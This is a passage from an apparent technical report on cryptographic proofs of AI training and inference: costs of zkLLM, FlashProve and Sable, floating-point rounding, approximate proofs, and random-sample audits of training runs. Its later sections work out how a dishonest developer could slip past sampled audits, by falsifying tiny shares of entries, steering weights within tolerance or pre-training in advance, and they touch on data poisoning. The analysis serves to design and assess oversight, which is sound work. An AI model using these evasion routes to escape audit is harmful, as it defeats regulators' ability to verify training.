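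Xia and colleagues report a ratio of only 249 for the same prover, on a model with 7 billion parameters. But their proof covered one of the model's 32 layers, and their ratio implies an ordinary computing time of 0.19 seconds, which is about what all 32 layers should need. If they compared the time to prove one layer with the time to run the whole model, the true ratio in their test was about 8,000.

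In the zkLLM paper, Sun and two colleagues wrote that extending zero-knowledge proofs to the training of large language models "may pose insurmountable challenges". All three had worked on zkDL, so they knew what a proof of training involves, but they gave no calculation to support this.

The published judgements therefore rest on thin evidence, but the obstacles behind them are real. Eight come up repeatedly. Five concern the resources the proof requires, two concern whether the proof describes the computation that the chips performed, and one concerns what the verifier learns about the developer's methods.

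### Cost

The enormous number of arithmetic operations in a large training run is, by itself, a weak reason to think that proving the run is impractical. A proof has to cover every operation, but sumcheck adds little to the work of a matrix product, and proportionally less as the matrices grow.

The size of the witness is a much better argument, because softmaxes, activation functions and rounding need separate work for every value. In a pass over 2,048 tokens, LLaMA-2 7B does about 3,300 multiplications for every attention score, so if proving each score took as long as 3,300 ordinary multiplications, proving the softmaxes would take as long as the pass itself.

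Field arithmetic exceeds this budget. A 256-bit number fills eight 32-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers takes 64 smaller products, and reducing the result modulo the prime takes about 64 more. These products run on the chip's integer units. Xia and colleagues measured about 10 trillion integer instructions per second on an A100, whose matrix units can do 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations per second. One field multiplication therefore takes at least as long as 2,000 of those 16-bit operations.

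Adding one value to a Pedersen commitment takes about a dozen field multiplications, equivalent to about 25,000 ordinary ones. That is more than seven times the budget for an attention score. zkLLM also splits each score into five digits and commits to several values for each digit. Given these numbers, one should expect an overhead in the hundreds or thousands.

Newer proof systems use smaller fields, whose elements fit a chip's integer units. But in Xia and colleagues' test on one transformer layer, moving from a 254-bit field with elliptic-curve commitments to a 31-bit field with hash-based ones cut the proving time by only about a third, and the proof grew sevenfold. A more promising idea is to build field arithmetic out of the low-precision matrix products that AI chips do best. Xia and colleagues cite TensorZKP, which does this and ran 36 times as fast as a conventional prover on a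 graphics chip, though the test did not involve a neural network.

Training from scratch changes every weight at every step, so the prover can't reuse its commitments to the weights as it can in low-rank fine-tuning. zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2 13B and 803 seconds to prove a forward pass. Even if the prover derives each new weight commitment from the old one, it must still commit to the gradient, which has as many entries as the weights. AdamW's running averages add two more tables of the same size.

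With one text sequence per step, this would more than double the work. But developers of large models use big batches, and a step changes the weights once no matter how many sequences it processes. For a batch of 500 sequences, or about a million tokens, proving the forward passes alone would take about 400,000 seconds at zkLLM's speed, while committing to the gradient and the two AdamW tables would take about 3,000. Changing weights are therefore a much smaller problem for the large runs that worry governments than for small experiments.

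A proof can run out of memory before its running time becomes a problem. Xia and colleagues tested a fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model that needed at least 45 gigabytes. The step did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes, but finished in 327 seconds on a chip with 80 gigabytes. With a model of only 270 million parameters, DeepProve, a prover for inference, used 60 gigabytes of the server's main memory for a 64-token input and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried.

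The problem would be worse for a 405-billion-parameter model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form and 13 terabytes as 256-bit field elements. But a prover can work through a model piece by piece, and where Xia and colleagues timed data movement, it took at most 8% of the proving time. More chips and better software can get around a shortage of memory but can't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

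No single improvement would remove most of the proving time across systems, because different provers spend their time on different steps. Among the systems that Xia and colleagues measured, computing the witness took 44% of zkLLM's time on 2,048 tokens, commitments took 56% of ZKTorch's time, and sumchecks took at least 80% of Expander's. Speeding up one step doesn't speed up the others. For example, they cite an accelerator, Chimera, that made sumcheck eight times as fast but the whole proof at most 1.64 times as fast. Their own four changes to zkLLM's code reduced its proving time for one layer from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

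### Does the proof describe what the chips did?

AI chips compute in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of operations can affect the final answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, so adding 0.4 twice leaves 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on which threads finish first, so two runs of the same updates would gradually diverge, as Shavit notes. The order of addition never matters in a finite field, so a proof over one covers a different computation from an ordinary training run.

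How much this matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. A hospital that wants a model trained only on approved records could accept one that the developer trained in whole numbers from the start. The proof would then cover the actual training run, and the remaining question would be whether the model is good enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained small image classifiers in whole numbers with little loss of accuracy, but none of the systems described so far has trained a billion-parameter model from scratch this way.

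An inspector in Shavit's scheme wants to know what a particular set of chips computed. If those chips used floating-point arithmetic, an integer approximation of their computation will produce different final weights from the ones logged, even if it is proved correct. This is Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main criticism of existing systems. They consider the mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the developer carried out specific operations on specific hardware.

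A prover could instead prove the floating-point operations themselves, but it would then lose the main advantage of sumcheck. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in whole numbers takes one rounding for each entry of the result, or about a million in total. In floating point, every partial sum may round, so the proof would have to account for up to about a billion roundings. The proof could also accept any result within a tolerance, but that gives a dishonest developer room to steer the weights, as in the design of VFT.

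Proving the exact floating-point run also requires the run to be repeatable down to the last bit, which looks like the easier part. Baker and colleagues think developers can control the sources of variation without much new research. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that fixing the order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% to 8.2%.

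Large runs use many more than eight chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. None of the systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare models a computation spread over several machines. This doesn't prevent a proof in exact arithmetic, because a sum comes out the same however many chips share the work, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the developer divided it.

In floating point, how the work is divided among chips matters because it determines the order in which partial sums are added. One common method splits each layer's matrices across the chips of a server and adds the partial results over fast links. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the standard software for this addition doesn't give repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes, and settings that make the results repeatable reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing special code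 for this step. Until that code exists, the low overhead measured on eight chips doesn't carry over to runs that split layers this way.

### What the verifier learns about the recipe

A proof of training can hide the data and the weights but still reveal how the developer trained the model. Balan and colleagues point out that the training process is often a trade secret, and that the proof or the program that checks it essentially encodes that process. The system by Liang and colleagues makes the architecture a public input, even though its proof covers no training steps. Baker and colleagues examined three other systems, including zkLLM and the one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, and found that all three reveal the architecture.

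The architecture and learning rate don't have to be public. The prover can run the training on a simulated general-purpose computer and prove that the simulated computer worked correctly. The public statement then contains only the program's hash, and the program itself, including the architecture and learning rate, is part of the private witness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to keep the training specification private in this way. According to *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025), no earlier approach to verifiable machine learning had combined a hidden architecture with short proofs and a prover whose work grows only in proportion to the computation.

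Hiding the training recipe also makes the proof less informative, because almost every model is the result of running some program on some data. To make the proof useful, the developer has to prove facts about the hidden program as well, for example that the run used fewer than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Someone has to choose those facts in advance, and a verifier who can't see the recipe won't notice anything unusual that the chosen facts don't cover.

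This objection matters most between rival companies or rival states, because a national regulator can often demand to see the training recipe and keep it confidential, as regulators do with other trade secrets.

### Two estimates

Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a step for a billion-parameter model would take 88,200 seconds, a little over a day. A run of 100,000 steps would then take a single prover about 280 years.

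The calculation is simple but not very reliable. The same scaling applied to zkDL, which took 0.86 seconds per step for a network of the same size, gives 100 days. That figure is too low, because zkDL's chip was already short of memory at 10 million parameters.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of the work. Kaizen's step on 16 small images took about 2.4 billion multiplications in the forward pass. A language model with a billion parameters has about 100 times as many parameters, but does about 10^15 multiplications in a step on a million tokens, which is 400,000 times as many. If proving time grew in proportion to the multiplications, proving the run would take about a million years. It should grow more slowly than that, because sumcheck is more efficient on larger matrices and part of Kaizen's time goes into recursion, but Kaizen leaves out softmax, which would add to the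 time.

A better estimate multiplies the time ordinary training takes by the overhead of proving it. Training a billion-parameter model on 100,000 batches of a million tokens each takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, or 22 days on one A100 at peak speed. If the proof takes 1,000 times as long, the rough figure from fine-tuning, it would take 61 years on the same chip.

The same method works for a frontier run if one multiplies the training cost instead of the training time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B costs between $60 million and $120 million.

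| Overhead | Basis | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fine-tuning steps, rough middle value | $60–120 billion |
| 4,700 | zkLLM's forward pass against an A100 at top speed | $280–560 billion |
| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' estimate | $30–60 trillion |

The last row is about a quarter to a half of what the world produces in a year. The first row is probably too low, since fine-tuning leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. Even so, it would take 16 million H100s to finish such a proof in the time Meta's 16,384 chips needed for training. Baker and colleagues' figure is about a hundred times too high, but their conclusion is still right for any developer that would have to pay for a complete proof with 2026 methods.

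At an overhead of 1,000, a proof that used as much computation as Meta used for training could certify a training run of 3.8 × 10^22 operations. That is about an eighth of the computation that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

There is no agreed limit on acceptable overhead, but expectations are far below 1,000 times the cost of training. Shavit says developers would accept a 1% increase in spending much more easily than 20%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set themselves a limit of less than 10%. Proving a whole run for a tenth of its price would require reducing the overhead ten-thousandfold, from 1,000 times the cost of training to 0.1 times.

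### Impractical or impossible?

No theorem rules out proving the training of a billion-parameter model, and in principle even the simple route protocol could cover a training run. No known result shows that a prover must do a thousand times as much work as the computation it certifies. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that current systems are impractical for frontier runs but call the limits "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental". They propose checking random samples of the computation to get around these limits, so they don't claim that a complete proof will become practical.

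The 280 years of work in the Kaizen estimate could be divided among machines, because Kaizen's tree-shaped version and Sun and colleagues' zkDL both let machines work on different steps at once.

Parallel provers need the weights from the start of each step, so the developer has to save them during training. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, keeping every version over 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could keep one version in a hundred and recompute the others if the run is exactly repeatable.

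With 10,000 machines, the 280 years shrink to about ten days. The developer still pays for 2.45 million machine-hours.

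## Does cheaper proof of inference make proof of training affordable?

In 2026, the overhead of proving what a language model computed for a given prompt fell from a factor of thousands to a factor below 100. This also reduces the overhead of proving training, because every training step begins with the same kind of forward pass, but some of the reduction depends on features of inference that training lacks.

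### How far the cost has fallen

zkLLM, the 2024 system that took a little over 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, combined sumcheck and lookups with a special protocol for attention. Its proof was under 200 kilobytes.

That proof covers a single pass, but a chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A proof that followed every step would grow with the square of the reply's length. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking the finished reply and proving that it is the correct output. It proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 with the work spread over several machines. This doesn't help with training, which already processes whole passages at once. The models were also tiny, with 124 and 270 million parameters.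 *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, February 2026) still described proofs of language-model inference as thousands of times slower than inference itself.

The big drop came in the autumn. Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November. Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a prover for models of about 32 billion parameters. The company Attestable reported similar speeds but has not published its code. To compare models of different sizes, the last column of this table divides the time per token by the number of parameters each token uses.

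| System | Year | Model | Hardware | Time per token | Per billion parameters used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | One A100 | 0.39 s | 30 ms |
| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | Ordinary processors | 0.34 s | 2,800 ms |
| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 s | 0.6 ms |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion used | One H100 | 0.009 s | 0.6 ms |
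| Sable | 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | 0.7 ms |

By this measure, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM. The H100 is roughly three times as fast as the A100 at matrix products, so better methods account for a factor of about 17. Most of the gain seems to come from using smaller numbers. zkLLM computes in a field of about 256 bits, FlashProve in one of 64 bits and Sable in one of 31. Xia and colleagues found that a smaller field is not enough by itself. Solberg also rebuilt the commitments, lookups and GPU code around the small field. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it skips some work that FlashProve has to do.

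### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. Its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them, so each token uses about 17 billion parameters (16.15 billion by Solberg's count).

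The provider first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte file that each customer downloads once. The prover then runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values with Merkle trees and proves that they follow from the committed weights. It processes 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at a time, at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a batch takes just under four minutes. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

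One commitment to the weights can serve up to 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. Each proof opens a few places in the encoded weights, and the commitment contains only enough randomness to hide a limited number of them.

Anthropic compared the chip time for proving with that of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much across all runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison counts only prompt reading. Writing a reply uses more chip time per token, so the overhead would be lower for a full chat service. Prompt reading is the right comparison for training, because both process whole passages at once.

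An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model, according to Anthropic figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is more than 5,000 times as long per token as FlashProve.

By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token per request. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply to a looser standard, with no measurable loss of speed. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and it does not check random sampling, which chatbots normally use to choose their words. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, but this security proof does not cover the fast code that generates and checks FlashProve's own proofs.

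FlashProve proves what a whole-number copy of the model would have computed, and the copy differs from the original. Anthropic scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. The two models still usually agree at any one position. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Still, a provider who serves the ordinary model cannot afterwards prove its replies exactly.

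PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements". FlashProve establishes which model produced an answer, so it could enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. It gives no evidence about how those models were trained.

### What changes in training

FlashProve saves a lot of time by reusing its commitment to the weights. Spread over 16 million requests, the 39-minute commitment adds about a seventh of a millisecond to each, compared with the nine seconds it takes to prove a request. In training, each commitment could be used for only one step.

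As with zkLLM, commitments add proportionally less time when each training step uses more tokens. A step on a million tokens would fill 41 of FlashProve's batches, and proving their forward passes would take about two and a half hours. Committing to the updated weights would take 39 minutes, adding a quarter to that. Committing to the gradient and AdamW's two running averages as well would make four commitments, which together would take about as long as proving the forward passes. With ten million tokens per step, the four commitments would take a tenth as long as proving the forward passes.

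This estimate is optimistic because the test used four-bit weights, which can take only 16 values. A training step usually changes a weight by far less than the gap between adjacent values, so the update would round to zero. The developer would have to commit to 16-bit or 32-bit weights, which hold four to eight times as much data. Hash-based commitments also lack the shortcut that lets a developer using Pedersen commitments compute the commitment to the new weights with almost no extra work.

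A mixture of experts also helps the prover less in training than in inference. An inference request uses only the experts its tokens are routed to, but an AdamW step updates all of them. The prover must therefore account for a gradient with 400 billion entries, although each token uses about 17 billion weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass. Ordinary training also does them, so they raise the overhead only if they are harder to prove than those in the forward pass. In VeriLoRA's tests, the two passes took similar times to prove, which is encouraging, but nearly all the weights were frozen.

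Computing gradients may need more precise numbers than inference does, which would undo part of the gain from small fields. Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers and works modulo a prime of about 2^31. A sum of 2^15 such products can reach 2^29, which fits below the prime. With 16-bit numbers, the same sum could reach 2^45 and would wrap around, so the prover would have to split the numbers into pieces or move to a larger field. FlashProve's 64-bit field is large enough to hold the sum.

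Attention computes its scores by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, which Sable stores in 8 bits. Solberg estimated that storing them in 12 bits, a much smaller improvement in precision, would make proofs take 30% longer for sequences of 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384 tokens.

Attention makes long sequences slower to prove, even when the total number of tokens is the same. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one sequence of 16,384. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, so its speed is weak evidence of how long proofs would take for models that train on much longer passages.

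### Can a model train in whole numbers?

The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B in Sable performs somewhat worse than the original. Its perplexity is 8.3% higher, while two common ways of compressing the model to 8 bits raise perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. It scores 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Many providers could accept this loss in exchange for a proof.

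Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a rounding error can affect every later step. Whole-number training could still work, because a model trained in this arithmetic from the start can adapt to the rounding, unlike a model converted afterward. But the encouraging results so far come from small image classifiers, and gradients are harder to round accurately than activations because so many of them are close to zero.

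The computation may also be slower even without a proof. Solberg had to write a special engine to run the whole-number model, and it took 38.8 seconds to read 32 prompts of 4,096 tokens. SGLang, a well-tuned program, took 14.6 seconds with the 8-bit model. Better engineering would close some of that gap. If the full gap remained, a developer would pay 2.7 times as much for training before generating any proof.

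### The best case for a large run

If all of these problems disappeared and the factor of 72 applied to a complete training run, a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, at $60 million to $120 million, would cost $4.3 billion to $8.6 billion to prove. To finish in the time Meta spent on training, the prover would need about 1.2 million H100s.

This is far below the $60 billion or more that an overhead of 1,000 implies, and a very large company could pay it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Proving one training run of a size that was at the frontier in 2024 would cost about as much.

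For the factor of 72 to hold, the following would have to be true:

- the backward pass is as easy to prove as the forward pass, multiplication for multiplication;
- batches are so large that the new commitments at every step hardly matter;
- the model trains well in the same low-precision whole numbers that FlashProve uses for inference;
- the prover keeps its speed on sequences much longer than 1,024 tokens;
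- the training run uses its chips no more efficiently than vLLM did in Anthropic's comparison.

The condition on efficiency almost certainly fails. FlashProve certifies about 1.8 trillion multiplications per second on a chip that can do nearly 500 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so its overhead is about 280 relative to the chip's top speed. Its overhead of 72 relative to vLLM implies that vLLM reached only about a quarter of that speed. A large training run can reach about half, in which case the overhead would be roughly 140 and the proof would cost $8 billion to $17 billion.

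Sable's timings support the same conclusion. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, measured against Sable's own whole-number engine. But SGLang reads a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds on the same type of chip, and the proof takes 92.5 seconds, about 200 times as long. Solberg prices such a proof at 6.4 cents. Scaling that to 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, with three times the work for the backward pass, gives about $9 billion.

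A factor of 72 is still 720 times the 10% limit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set. If methods kept improving 17-fold every two years, they would close the gap in four to five years. That pace is unlikely to last, because much of the gain came from switching to small fields and low-precision numbers, a switch provers can make only once.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

A developer who could prove something about ordinary floating-point training would not need a whole-number version. Cryptographers have begun to design proofs in which the prover and the verifier both compute approximately. Bitan and colleagues presented a version of sumcheck that works this way at EUROCRYPT 2026. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea from single sums to whole circuits, using a version of the GKR method.

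Their guarantee uses two thresholds. If the claimed output is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer, the verifier always accepts an honest prover. If it is further away than a larger distance Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. Between the two thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject. The exact answer is the one perfect arithmetic would give, so the guarantee does not depend on any particular way of rounding.

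Approximate checks need a new argument because a cheating prover can shrink its error a little at a time. Suppose a prover claims a total for 1,024 numbers that is too high by 1. In the first round of sumcheck, it must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to the false total. It can add one half to the correct polynomial, so the next claim is wrong by only one half, whatever challenge the verifier draws. Repeating this halves the error each round. After ten rounds the error is 1/1,024, and a verifier that tolerates errors of 0.001 will accept. This trick fails in a finite field, where halving an error doesn't bring it closer to zero. Half of 1 modulo 101 is 51, for example, and an exact check rejects any nonzero error.

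The verifier's tolerance at the end therefore has to be much smaller than the error it must rule out at the start. Das and colleagues set the tolerances backward, from the circuit's input to its output, so that a large error in the output still exceeds the tolerance at every later check. They also keep all the random challenges on the complex unit circle, where powers of a number never grow in magnitude, so the rounding errors don't grow with them.

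The required precision rises with the depth of the circuit. For a circuit with L layers and S operations, and a probability ε of accepting a false claim, the number of bits between Δ₀ and Δ grows roughly as

L · log S · log(L · log S / ε).

One pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes about 2^45 operations. The formula then gives about 100,000 bits, assuming 100 layers, ε = 0.001 and a value of 1 for its unstated constant. Such a circuit would need more than 100 layers. Ordinary training uses 16 or 32 bits, so an honest developer's result would fall far outside Δ₀. The formula gives an upper limit on the bits needed, and a sharper analysis might lower it considerably.

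Das and colleagues prove theorems and report no implementation. Their circuits consist of additions and multiplications, so a developer would also have to replace softmax and ReLU with polynomials. Small errors accumulate over a training run. Even if every step were within Δ of the exact result, the weights after 100,000 steps could be much further from the exact ones.

The closest thing to a working system, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), instead keeps the proof exact and uses it to check approximate results. The provider runs the model in its normal floating-point form and commits to the inputs and outputs of each operation. The proof recomputes a random selection of these operations and shows that each output is within the rounding error the chip could have caused. Each check starts from the committed inputs, so errors do not build up from one operation to the next. In tests on five models,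 the limits rejected no honest results among 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof took 450 seconds of chip time and was 8 megabytes.

Song has not finished the proof that this fast version is zero-knowledge. With the default settings, a provider could get up to half of the computation wrong and still pass. The system covers only inference, where an error within the rounding limit affects only one reply. In training, such an error would enter the weights, and a dishonest developer could choose errors that push the weights in the same direction at every step.

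## Can proving a random sample of the computation stand in for the whole run?

The estimates in the billions of dollars are for proving every operation in a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper scheme in which the developer commits to everything its chips compute, an auditor picks a few parts of that computation at random, and the developer proves only those. They estimate that this would slow training by less than 10% and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Chips custom-built for verification would take six to ten years.

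VeriML already proved randomly selected training steps in 2019, and Balan and colleagues describe zkMLaaS, which does much the same for outsourced training. The 2026 design also samples within each step, down to single matrix entries, and checks the floating-point arithmetic the chips actually performed.

### The protocol

Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order in which chips add partial sums, the rule for picking batches and the random seed. The developer publishes a single hash covering the specification, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights, but keeps the specification itself private. The auditor then picks some records from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that step. This first proof links the published hash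 to a computation that the cluster can run.

During training, the chips hash six tables of numbers per layer: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the attention output. The developer publishes the Merkle roots in a hash chain. The auditor's own recorder hashes the traffic on the cables between servers. Without this independent record, every commitment would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set of them for a computation that never happened.

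The auditor picks a random seed before training starts and publishes a commitment to it. Once the chain is complete, the auditor signs the last link and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer can't plan its cheating to avoid the checks because it doesn't know them in advance, and the commitment prevents the auditor from changing the selection after seeing the chain.

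In the six-weight network from earlier, suppose the auditor's seed selects the bottom-left entry of the hidden values, which comes from the record (0.3, 0.6) and the first column of weights, (0.5, 0.4). The developer loads the stored weights, reruns the step, and feeds the record, the column and the result, 0.39, into the proof. The proof shows that all three match the published roots, and that 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4, rounded the way the chip rounds, gives 0.39. If the chip sent that entry to another server, the proof also shows that the same number appears in the recorded traffic.

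The proof system still works in a finite field. It splits each floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, and proves that the chip combined and rounded these correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at about 90 constraints (the equations in a proof) for each multiplication and addition. At that rate, proving every matrix product in one step of Llama 3.1 405B on a 2,048-token passage would take about 2 × 10^17 constraints. Sampling 4,605 entries from each product, and fewer in attention, cuts the total to 2.6 × 10^13, a saving of about 8,500 times. (The paper gives 82,000 times, which doesn't follow from the matrix sizes it lists.)

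### What 4,605 samples can catch

Suppose a fraction f of the entries in a table are wrong. A randomly chosen entry is correct with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices are all correct with probability (1 − f)^k. The auditor therefore finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

In the paper's example, f = 1% and k = 4,605, so the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4605, or about 8 × 10^−21. This agrees with the paper's figure of 10^−20. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the table, so sampling takes relatively less computation as models grow.

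The formula is much less kind to small errors.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples catch it | Samples needed for a miss probability of 10^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost certain | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 460,000 |
| One in a million | 0.46% | 46 million |

If one entry in a million is wrong, the cheating goes undetected more than 99% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, because a layer's output for a 2,048-token passage has only 33.6 million entries, and checking all of them would take less work than drawing 46 million samples.

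Proofs in exact arithmetic don't have this weakness. Sumcheck and Freivalds's method mix all the entries with random weights, so a single wrong entry almost certainly changes the total. In floating point, the two sides of such a check add the numbers in different orders and round differently, so an honestly computed result would fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that approximate versions of sumcheck will solve this. They also point out that the exact check would work directly if developers trained in 8-bit integers with 32-bit running totals. As of their paper, no frontier developer had done this for a whole pre-training run.

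The design checks attention less thoroughly than the other operations. Fast attention code never writes its scores to the chip's main memory, so the developer has no stored scores to hash, and the proof has to recompute each sampled output from the queries, keys and values. To limit this computation, the design samples 500 attention outputs instead of 4,605. If 1% of all attention outputs are wrong, a sample of 500 misses every error about 0.7% of the time, compared with about 10^−20 for a sample of 4,605.

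### Picking the right step

The auditor also has to sample a step where the developer cheated. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is 0.99^1,000, or about 4.3 × 10^−5. That is still a strong deterrent, but, as with VeriML, a single false step is hard to find. If the run has 100,000 steps, a sample of 1,000 includes the false one only 1% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state both limits plainly, but in an appendix, while the 10^−20 figure is in the main text.

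The strong guarantee also costs far more than the paper's suggested budget. A proof that samples every layer of one step takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs around $14,000, so a thousand of them would cost $14 million, or 14% of a $100 million training run. The suggested budget is only $326,000, which pays for ten of these full-step proofs, 600 proofs covering one or several layers, and 10,000 checks of one operation each.

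Suppose that in 1% of the steps, one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products is false. Even if checking a false product always exposed it, the checks covered by the $326,000 budget would catch the developer only about one time in six.

The $14,000 figure is also too low for a realistic step, because it assumes the step trains on only one 2,048-token passage. Each entry in the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking it takes more work as the batch grows. With a million tokens per step, the same full-step proof would need about 15 times as many constraints.

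### Do small deviations matter?

A random sample is mostly enough to enforce limits on computing power, because a developer who wants to exceed a legal threshold has to hide a lot of computation, which is easy to detect. If it trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its batches contain records that aren't in the committed dataset. Seven random checks would catch this 99% of the time, while catching 10% extra data as reliably takes 49 checks. A larger model than declared would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, and extra training steps would show up in the recorded traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at $15,000 to $25,000.

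The design still shares the weakness of any proof that only commits to the starting weights. A developer could do most of its training beforehand and appear to stay under the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of where the initial weights came from as a later upgrade.

Small deviations are more worrying if the auditor wants to rule out hidden behavior. A developer could falsify a few entries in one place and compute everything afterward correctly from the false values, so the later checks would all pass even though the false entries had influenced every later result. One of the largest weight matrices in Llama 3.1 405B has 872 million entries, so falsifying one in a million would change about 870 weights, each to any value the number format allows. The changes would be harder to detect if the developer kept them in one matrix. If they were spread at the same rate over all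 the large matrices, a full-step proof would sample about four million entries from those matrices' gradients and detect the cheating 98% of the time.

It is unclear how much harm 870 altered weights could do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a deviation can be and still be worthwhile for a cheater. Evidence from data poisoning suggests that small amounts can matter. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of malicious samples, so the harmful share of the data shrinks as the training set grows. A test designed to find 1% deviations is badly suited to detecting such small shares.

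Honest runs contain errors too. AI chips produce a wrong result without reporting a fault about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's takes around ten million chip-hours, so it should contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would eventually accuse an honest developer, and a dishonest developer could blame its changes on the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no test that reliably distinguishes hardware errors from deliberate changes.

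### Can GPU results be made repeatable?

The scheme works only if the developer can rerun a step and get exactly the same bits. Otherwise an honest developer's answers won't match the roots it published, and it will fail the audit.

In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' test on eight H100 chips, making the code repeatable slowed training by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, which is 23% to 82% slower in the repeatable version. Longer passages would presumably slow training further. Runs that split each layer across several chips would lose perhaps another 6% to 10% of each step until somebody writes special code for adding the partial results.

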